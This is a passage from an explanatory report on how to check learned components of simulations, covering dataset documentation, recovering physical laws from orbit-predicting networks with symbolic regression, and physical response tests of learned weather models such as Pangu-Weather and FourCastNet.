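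This case is easier than the pneumonia case in one respect, because the rules are written down and the range safety officer has a copy. The standard datasheet has no question about them, but Gebru and colleagues expected each field to add its own questions. A useful one for exercise data would be "Which rules restricted the people in these recordings, and would those rules apply in the situation the simulation represents?" A reviewer who knew the answer could reject the component for studies of warning time, or engineers could write the low-level approach by hand.

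Other differences between an exercise and a war are not in any rule book. For example, the pilots in an exercise know that nobody is shooting at them.

### Where to look and whom to ask

Defenders of documentation can accept most of this. They don't need a datasheet to list every assumption, only to show reviewers where to look and whom to ask. A Google team labeled people's apparent age in photographs, and its data card showed that nearly 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown". The card didn't explain why, but it was useful because it led reviewers to ask whether that was acceptable. Many of the people turned out to be tiny, and 30 percent of the boxes marking them each covered less than 1 percent of the image. The team then added an explanation to the card.

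Writing the documentation can also expose faults in a dataset. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) reports that writing a datasheet years late for BookCorpus, a collection of books widely used to train language models, revealed copyright problems and duplicates. Another Google team spent about 20 hours on a card for a translation dataset and rethought parts of the dataset's design as a result. That is little effort compared with a single test flight. Documentation is most useful before collection begins, when the program can still add a winter deployment or a second crew.

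This defense depends on readers being able to find the right person. Rondina and colleagues audited 100 datasets and found that only 30 gave a contact for the owner and 8 identified the people who had collected the data. For a military dataset, the person who remembers the summer crews may have changed posts twice before the review. Naming an office with a duty to answer questions would be more useful than naming a person.

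Current advice strongly favors dataset documentation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* calls good documentation necessary but not sufficient for checking reliability. "Necessary" is a little too strong, since researchers found the asthma pattern by inspecting a readable model, but a program with neither a readable model nor a datasheet is poorly equipped to check reliability.

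There is little experimental evidence that datasheets help people find faults. The most relevant study is *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional assignment from a jewelry chain that wanted to recognize repeat offenders in its stores. She selected 171 photographs for them, of which 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people, and had the engineers think aloud as they worked. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to work out the details.

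That is encouraging, but the planted fault was easy to find with a datasheet, because the composition questions directly cover the makeup of the data. Anyone could also see it by looking through the photographs. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was on many people's minds. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a controlled experiment with 16 participants, but it tested a tool for writing model documentation, not whether reviewers who read the documentation find more faults.

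A test closer to accreditation would plant a relation between variables in the data, such as good crews coinciding with humid weather. Half the reviewers would get the data and the network, and the other half would also get a datasheet written by someone who did not know about the planted relation. If the second group found the relation no more often, a program would do better to spend those 20 hours comparing averages by crew.

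## Planetary orbits: recovering the physical law a network has learned

Interpretability, the other main candidate for replacing conceptual model review, examines the trained network instead of its data and tries to recover the relation it learned. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists already know the answer. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

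where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A reviewer can compare whatever comes out of a network with this formula.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the solar system. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried the same with a network that predicted orbits very accurately, but got five different wrong formulas.

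### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Both groups used the symbolic regression program PySR. It starts with many candidate formulas, compares a few at a time and copies the better ones with small changes, such as a different operation, an extra term or a part taken from another formula. Now and then it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants. Finally, it lists the most accurate formula found at each length.

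Length is roughly the number of symbols. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) gives the example 3x + a, which has a length of five because it contains three quantities and two operations. Users can make complicated operations, such as logarithms, count for more.

Longer formulas usually fit better, so the program also needs a way to decide when extra length is worthwhile. It scores each formula against the next shorter one on the list:

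score = ln(error of shorter formula / error of this formula) / added length

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) presents the method that Lemos and colleagues later extended. It lists candidate formulas for a simulated inverse-square force in two dimensions. The table shows the longer candidates, with scores calculated from their errors. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two bodies, and m₂ is the mass of the body that exerts the force.

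| Formula | Length | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −184 Δy / r² | 8 | 914 | 0.25 |
| −142 m₂Δy / r³ | 12 | 160 | 0.44 |
| (2.78 − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 14 | 131 | 0.10 |
| (31.6 Δx − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 16 | 69 | 0.32 |
| (3.61 + 20.9 Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 18 | 42 | 0.25 |
| (6.07 + 19.9 m₂Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| The same form with one more constant added | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

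The r³ is correct because Δy/r gives only the direction of the force, which leaves 1/r² for its strength. The formula of length 12 has the best score by a narrow margin, but the formula of length 20 has about a ninth of its error and includes the horizontal part of the force. A reviewer should therefore ask for the whole list of formulas, not only the one with the best score.

### A graph network with a place for the force

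Lemos and colleagues used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing. The positions came from an ephemeris that NASA computes by fitting equations of motion to measurements, so the data were much cleaner than raw telescope records.

Their graph network treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a connection. It predicts accelerations in four steps:

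1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. It returns a vector.
2. The program applies this vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other.
3. It adds up all the vectors acting on each body.
4. It divides each sum by that body's adjustable number to get the acceleration.

Step 2 is Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite reaction. Step 4 is the second law, F = ma, so the vector represents a force and the adjustable number represents a mass. Training sets the weights of the small network and all the masses except the Sun's, which the researchers fixed at 1. They randomly rotated the whole system during training so that the network would not favor any direction. They did not specify how the force depends on mass or distance.

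The trained network's orbits stayed close to the real ones for several months before drifting away. Its masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. Lemos and colleagues then took 500 samples of the small network's inputs and outputs and ran symbolic regression on them, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score was

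**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

which is Newton's law with the direction included (**r** is the displacement between the bodies). When they put this formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. The predicted orbits were then as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so its orbit contains almost no information about that mass. Anyone who can read the formula can see this and knows which masses to get from another source.

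### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the architecture behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the transformer predict a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

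To find out what the transformer had learned, they developed the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave the question open. The probe gives the network a little new data and examines how it fills in the rest:

1. The researchers state which quantities should matter. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state.
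2. They make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the value to predict is a different weighted sum of those quantities.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, meaning that they train it a little further.
4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies. They compare this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

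In symbols, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. If the transformer relied on the Newtonian state, pairs that are similar for the oracle would also be similar for the transformer. They were not. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

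Vafa and colleagues also tried the probe on the board game Othello, where it gives two scores with a maximum of 1. One measures whether a network treats different move sequences the same way when they lead to the same board, and the other measures whether it tells different boards apart. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 percent of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. Further tests suggested that the trained transformer tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. It didn't need to tell those boards apart for its training task, but a new task might require it.

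Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
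| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

An expert could quickly reject all five of these formulas without new data. Three leave out distance, and none contains both masses. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so in samples 2 and 5 the force on one planet is always less than twice the force on any other. The simulated orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and under Newton's law that range alone changes the force by a factor of almost 20,000.

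Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is probably too strong, because all five sets of predictions came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. A simpler explanation is that no short formula describes that function, so each search returned a different poor fit. Under either explanation, a reviewer has no usable conceptual model to examine.

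### Equal accuracy with and without a readable force

The networks' different structures are the obvious explanation for their different results, but the two experiments can't confirm this because they also used different data and training targets. In the graph network, one component had to output the force, so the researchers could record its inputs and outputs. The transformer had no such component, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that transformers in general keep no internal state with an explicit interpretation. Vafa and colleagues also attribute the graph network's earlier success to the laws of motion built into it.

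Cranmer and colleagues made a much better controlled comparison. They trained graph networks on the same simulated particles and changed only the size of the vector computed for each pair of particles. The vector had 100 components in some networks and one per spatial dimension (two or three) in others. The last column shows how well the true force accounts for the vector, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

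| Simulated force | Components | Prediction error | Match with true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square, 2 dimensions | 100 | 1.6 | 0.004 |
| Inverse-square, 2 dimensions | 2 | 1.6 | 0.993 |
| Inverse-square, 3 dimensions | 100 | 4.0 | 0.002 |
| Inverse-square, 3 dimensions | 3 | 3.6 | 0.994 |
| Springs, 2 dimensions | 100 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Springs, 2 dimensions | 2 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

Results validation would hardly distinguish the networks in each pair, yet only one of them has a force that a reviewer can find.

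There is a mathematical reason for this. Let e₁ and e₂ be the vectors from two neighboring particles, and let φ be the function that turns their sum into an acceleration. (The argument ignores mass.) Forces add up, so a network that is right for any number of particles must satisfy

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

This makes φ a linear function. If e has as many components as the acceleration, φ can generally be inverted, so e must be the true force, possibly rotated or stretched. If e has 100 components, many different vectors produce the same acceleration, and nothing in training steers e toward a readable one.

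Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (*SymTorch*, 2026) repeated the experiment with four kinds of force and looked for a formula for two components of each. They recovered the correct form in four of eight cases from networks with 100 components and in all eight from networks with two. They also recovered all eight by starting with 100 components and removing the least active ones during training, which they say avoids having to know the right number beforehand. Some formulas contained a small stray constant or only one of the two directions.

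In both gravity-like simulations, the formulas lacked the mass of the body being pulled. The component was computing accelerations instead of forces, which made no difference to the predictions. Lemos and colleagues' network excludes this possibility, because two bodies pull on each other with equal force but accelerate by different amounts if their masses differ. A label such as "force" on an architecture diagram is therefore a claim about the component that somebody has to check.

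### Forces or ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to Vafa and colleagues, and examines the transformer they released. The transformer's position bins are each about 2 million kilometres wide. It began training with no information about which bins are neighbors, and learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from the transformer's internal code for it had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and in these estimates a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't locate a planet reliably can't compute its distance from the Sun, which it needs to compute the force.

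Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits. They used continuous coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the past positions so the transformers would learn to tolerate their own small errors. The number of past positions available to a transformer largely determined what the researchers could read from it.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
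|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is that, for short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A transformer given only two positions needs the acceleration, and therefore the force, to make a good prediction. Given 100, it can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. Limiting the history assumes much less than building in Newton's laws of motion, but it is still a design decision made before training.

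The transformers with long histories predicted orbits more accurately, so a program that chose the network with the smallest error would choose one that fits an ellipse. That may be fine, because an ellipse is a correct conceptual model for a satellite that only coasts. But if the satellite fires its thrusters, an ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the burn will be wrong, and tests on coasting satellites would never reveal the error. A component that works from the last two positions would recover soon after the burn.

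The result is narrower than the word "Newtonian" suggests. Every simulated planet orbited the same star and mass did not vary, so the experiment tested only how force depends on position. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for. Reading a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it.

### Could the test have produced the wrong formulas?

A wrong formula is evidence against a network only if the search would have found the right one. Vafa and colleagues checked this by applying the same search to an oracle that received the true masses and positions, and it recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The search could therefore find the law even though it allowed sines and cosines, which Lemos and colleagues had excluded.

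The oracle had an advantage, however, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so no one could calculate the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In a test on our solar system, they also rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They then trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the search returned another wrong law, m₁/e^r. Missing information about mass may have made the main result worse, but it doesn't explain the failure.

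Fine-tuning poses a harder problem because several studies cited in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) suggest that it may only add "thin wrappers" around what a network already represents. If so, the transformer's failure shows that the force was not readily available, but the network may still have contained some trace of it. Liu and colleagues' finding about the position bins supports the original conclusion without relying on fine-tuning.

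The rule for choosing a formula can also mislead. Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to a small language model's answers to sums of two three-digit numbers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was among the candidates, but a long expression containing a sine scored highest. They take this to mean that the model mostly adds correctly but makes some systematic errors. A reviewer who saw only the highest-scoring formula might conclude that the model could not add at all.

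### Where a correct formula holds

A correct formula can also mislead, because it describes the network only in the range that was sampled. Suppose a reviewer applies symbolic regression to the radar component with the logarithmic curve, using cross-sections between 1 and 10 square metres. If the search allows powers but not logarithms, it will probably return a power of cross-section with an exponent near one quarter, which fits the curve to within a few percent. The reviewer would recognize the radar range equation and approve the component, which would still predict 6 km for the small missile.

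Developers can avoid this by running the formula in the simulation instead of the network, as Lemos and colleagues did. Reviewers can then validate the formula as they would any other written relation. If developers keep the network, they should at least measure how far its output departs from the formula's over the whole intended range.

There is some evidence that formulas also extrapolate better than the networks they came from. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how dense dark matter is around a given clump, leaving out the densest fifth of the cases, and then extracted a formula from the network.

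| | Error on the training data | Error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

Tan and colleagues found something similar for a simulated chaotic system. On the trajectory used to train the network, the formulas had nearly twice the network's error, but they did better on average over 200 trajectories with new starting points.

These are only two cases, and a short formula can still be wrong outside the data it was fitted to. Lemos and colleagues say their formula should work at any scale, even for galaxies, because it is correct. Physicists know it is correct from centuries of other evidence, not from 500 samples of one solar system. The dark matter formula was new, so only the test cases supported it.

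### Requiring readable structure before training

A program that wants a readable relation has to ask for it before training, because it may be impossible to extract one afterwards. For the ship-defense network, developers could start from the range equation, in which the factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = a(cross-section) + b(atmosphere) + c(radar settings) + …

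Each term can be a separate small network with a few inputs. A reviewer could plot the term for cross-section against the logarithm of cross-section and expect a straight line with a slope of one quarter, whereas the logarithmic curve would bend. If the term for the atmosphere showed that humid air extends the range, an expert could investigate why and might trace the effect to the summer crews.

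Splitting the network also makes the search feasible. In an illustration by Cranmer and colleagues, two unknown functions each have a billion possible formulas. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, compared with two billion formulas when searching for each separately.

The split is itself an assumption and can be wrong. For example, the effect of humid layers above the sea depends on antenna height, so separate terms for atmosphere and height would miss that dependence. But the assumption is written down, so a radar engineer can object to it.

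*MorphingNet* (October 2026) describes a newer approach, in which the whole network can be read as a formula. The network's units are ordinary mathematical functions, such as sines and products. Training reduces the unneeded units to exactly zero, and the developer can then write out the rest as a formula and simplify it. In the paper's example, a two-layer network can represent y = 2 sin(x₁) x₂ + 1. Because the formula is written out from the network itself, the two can't disagree outside the sampled range, though the formula may still be wrong there.

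All of these designs need someone who knows the subject well enough to choose the structure. Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and had chosen convenient coordinates. Experts on radar or missile flight have comparable knowledge. A program without such experts can still require small components with measurable outputs, but it has less reason to expect a short formula to exist.

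## Weather models learned from data: testing physical responses

Symbolic regression is unlikely to explain a network that forecasts weather, because no short formula turns today's weather into tomorrow's. Meteorologists have instead tested such networks by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as physical theory predicts. These response tests are a good guide to how experts can check a component whose internal workings they can't interpret, because the physics is well understood and forecasting centers already use learned models in daily operations.

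Many military simulators also use weather as an input. Humidity, for example, is one of the ship-defense network's twenty inputs, and a program might well take it from a learned forecast.

### How a learned model steps the atmosphere forward

A conventional weather model solves the equations for moving air, heat and moisture on a grid, in time steps of seconds to minutes. For processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds, it uses simplified formulas called parameterizations. A learned model replaces all of this with a network N:

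x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the program feeds the network's output back in as the next input.

One of the most closely examined models is Pangu-Weather, which researchers at Huawei published in 2023. Its state is made up of temperature, humidity, wind and the height of the pressure surface at 13 pressure levels, plus pressure, temperature and wind near the ground. The grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

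A reviewer can find one limit in that list of variables without running the model. The lowest level with a humidity value is 1000 hectopascals (hPa), usually about 100 metres above the sea. However accurate its forecasts are, the model therefore can't represent a humid layer 20 metres deep that bends radar waves around the horizon, an effect that matters for ship defense.

### Assumptions inherited from the training data

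Most learned weather models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Because observations leave large gaps, ECMWF runs a physics model with grid points about 31 km apart and repeatedly corrects it with the available measurements. ERA5 stays close to the measurements where they are dense but is largely the physics model's output elsewhere, so a network trained on it learns that model's assumptions along with the weather.

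The effect is clear in tropical cyclones. A 31 km grid is too coarse for a storm's core, and ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore had to adapt the definition of Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, to ERA5 in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They required a central pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Only 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 qualified, although the world averages five to seven Category 5 storms a year.

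Results validation against ERA5 would not reveal this weakness, because the network and the reference data share it. Further training on better data may not remove it either. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined GenCast and FGN, two models trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's sharper operational data. For storms from 2025, both models still produced winds that were too weak and closer to ERA5's than to the operational data's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove ERA5 is the cause.

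Inheritance also helps reviewers. ERA5's physics model has a written conceptual model, so an expert can look up its parameterizations and ask which ones matter for the intended use. A defense program that trains a network on an older simulation's output can review that simulation's conceptual model in the same way.

But a network may inherit its source's errors without its physics. In a cyclone, the push of air toward the low-pressure center roughly balances the effects of the Earth's rotation and of the air's own circular motion:

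g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Gradient-wind balance relates the wind speed around a storm to the slope of a pressure surface, the distance from the storm's center, gravity and the strength of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but that forecasts by FourCastNet, a network trained on ERA5, violated it within about 200 km of the center. Reviewers therefore have to test the network itself for each physical property it is expected to inherit from its training data.

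One remedy is to add measurements to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global analyses and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as good as those from leading operational models with one day less lead time. Its inputs were far coarser than those of regional models, so coarse data alone do not rule out good intensity forecasts.

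### Four disturbances

Metamorphic tests suit weather models because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any single run. For example, meteorologists can't predict exactly what would happen if a developing hurricane suddenly lost all its moisture, but they know the storm should weaken.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, applied four such disturbances to Pangu-Weather. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, and subtracted the change that the network would make to it in one step:

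x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any movement must come from the disturbance, which is either a change to the starting state or a constant push f. The average atmosphere is also smoother than any real day, so the network had never trained on anything like it.

| Disturbance | What theory predicts | What Pangu-Weather did |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day near the equator, around 120° east | Winds converge along the equator, with rotating flow on either side; waves spread to higher latitudes | Produced this pattern over 20 days, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere |
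| A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific in winter | A surface storm forms east of the trough, and further disturbances spread downstream | Did so within four days, and produced small polar storms; in summer, development was much weaker |
| A 100-metre dip in a pressure surface, with no accompanying wind | Air rushes toward the dip, then the Earth's rotation turns it until it flows around the dip | Wind reached 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three; after six it flowed almost entirely around the dip |
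| Low-pressure areas of various depths over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | Only strong enough lows become hurricanes, and they need moisture; stronger storms drift farther north | Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify; stronger ones did and took more northerly tracks; without water vapor, a strong one decayed |

The third result is especially persuasive because it involves timing. At 40° north, the Earth's rotation turns the direction of a pendulum's swing by a quarter circle in about nine hours, so it is plausible that the wind would come close to balance in six hours. When Hakim and Masanam put the same dip on the equator, where this effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

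Local disturbances in the model spread at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this.

They concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics. That conclusion is reasonable for these four cases, but they chose the tests subjectively and did not run the same experiments on a physics model. They described the agreement as qualitative, "if not quantitative". An accreditation authority would need numbers, so before the test, experts should write down how large the response ought to be and how far the network's response may differ from it.

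### A realistic pattern at the wrong strength

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), a study from ECMWF, found that Pangu-Weather lost detail in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km, despite its 28 km grid. Vertical air motion over the oceans was about 40 percent weaker than in physics-based forecasts with the same nominal grid. For Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa five and a half days ahead, while ECMWF's physics model forecast 957 hPa and the actual value was 944 hPa.

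The balance between wind and pressure was also wrong in Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Away from the equator, most of the wind flows along lines of equal pressure, but a smaller part crosses them, making air rise and rain fall. Bonavita found that this smaller part was too weak and weakened further as the forecast went on. Hakim and Masanam had found that the wind in the same model turned in the right direction. The two findings are compatible, because a test that checks only the direction of a response will miss an error in its size.

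This weakness also improves the usual accuracy scores. In an invented example, a storm raises the wind by 30 metres per second at one grid point. A forecast that puts the full storm at the neighboring point has a total squared error of 900 + 900 = 1,800. A forecast with no storm has an error of 900. A forecast that spreads 15 metres per second over each of the two points has an error of only 450, although it never reaches the storm's full strength. Bonavita attributes at least part of Pangu-Weather's accuracy advantage to such smoothing. A program that picked its weather model by average error alone could get forecasts unsuitable for studying how aircraft perform in storms.

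### Small errors that grow too slowly

In physics models, even a tiny disturbance grows very fast inside thunderstorms, spreads outward and after about two weeks changes the largest weather patterns. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It limits forecasting because, beyond some point, better measurements of the starting state hardly extend the useful forecast.

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Small errors grew so slowly that, according to LMU Munich, the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

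*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig, tested Pangu-Weather and five newer models. They ran each model from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics model, with a grid fine enough to simulate large thunderclouds directly. In ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

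Selz and Craig also looked for five other signs of the butterfly effect, including errors that grow where it rains and at the smallest scales first, and a limit to predictability. None of the learned models showed all six signs consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed none. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, had fast error growth and a predictability limit of about 15 days, as expected, but its errors were spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain, and they came from rounding and other numerical noise. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

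A reviewer who had tested only the speed of growth would have approved GraphCast for the wrong reason. Testing several consequences of the same mechanism is safer, and running a component on different hardware is an easy additional check.

The evidence is limited to experiments that started from a single date in June 2021 and used another simulation as the reference, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change. Selz and Craig found no sign that the fault harms everyday forecasts, where the starting errors are much larger.

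In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the fault to the training data. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks that received every variable at every time step reproduced fast error growth. Networks that received only the slow variables, at intervals ten times longer, did not reproduce it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

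Pangu-Weather has the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but does not reproduce the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the 1-hour network continuously, something like the effect appeared, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

They also trained a network to infer past weather from present weather. It succeeded up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the forward network. Friction and mixing should make this backward inference practically impossible because they erase information about earlier conditions.

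Training on data with a fixed time step thus implicitly assumes that fast and small processes matter only through their average effect on large ones. Dataset documentation would list a 24-hour step, but few readers would recognize that it reflects an assumption about physics. The assumption works well for forecasting next week's weather but badly for studying how far ahead weather can be forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that a learned model is not necessarily wrong because it disagrees with a physics model.

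### Withholding the strongest storms

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the available record. Military planners often face the equivalent, such as a weapon faster than any that testers have tracked. Sun and colleagues created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, then testing the network on storms that strong.

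They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which is roughly every Category 3 to 5 storm |
| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random but sparing the strong storms |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples with such storms in the Western Pacific |
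| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples with such storms in the North Atlantic |

The random set serves as a control because the second set has 25 percent fewer samples than the full one, and less data alone could make forecasts worse. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, for 25 in all. They tested the networks on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states per storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts for each training set and starting time.

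Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Networks trained on the full and random sets forecast this intensification about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts had Lee's central pressure falling below 970 hPa. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would initially weaken and that its central pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days.

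The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while a storm was still weak, the network intensified it for about a day, then almost stopped intensifying it as it approached the strength of the strongest storms in the training data. The network weakened storms that were already stronger than that when the forecast began. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The network's output contained no sign of the error, so an emergency planner relying on it would have prepared for a moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

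Ordinary tests did not reveal this, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong ones. The balance between wind and pressure was about equally bad in networks that could forecast Category 5 storms and in those that could not. A program that had used this balance as its acceptance test would have learned very little about how well a network forecasts extreme storms.

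Transfer between ocean basins worked better. Networks trained without strong storms in one basin still forecast intensification there, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans, although their inputs implicitly indicate the location.

However, models trained without strong tropical cyclones could not learn to forecast them from storms outside the tropics, even though the data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) examines the same idea for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. For a reviewer, whether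 the training data contain a similar event with the same causes matters more than whether the event is new to a region.

The study tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. FourCastNet was already an older design, chosen partly because it takes relatively little computing to train, though training each network still took about a week on four graphics processors. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same problem because they learn in the same way, but have not shown this.

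### The same test on radar records

Withholding data is practical for small components, which may train in minutes, and it needs no theory. Suppose the developer of the radar component with the logarithmic curve had set aside every target below 3 square metres and fitted the same kind of curve to the rest. The curve would predict 89 km for a target of 1 square metre, but the records show 100 km. This 11 percent error exceeds the 5 percent tolerance, so the developer would have known not to use the curve for small missiles.

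The test can also cover factors that are not inputs to the network, such as the radar crew. If the log identifies the crews, the developer can train the network without the best crew's records and then test it on those records. If that crew detects targets at 110 km and the others at 100 km, the predictions for its records will be about 10 km short. An expert would then have reason to ask how the crews differed.

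A good result is harder to interpret, because a component that extrapolates well from 3 square metres down to 1 may still fail at 0.0625, which is much farther from its data.

### Physical features inside the networks

Researchers have also started examining the internal workings of learned weather models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that developers optimize these models to reproduce a dataset "without regard to prior physical knowledge", so any physics they learn must come from the data.

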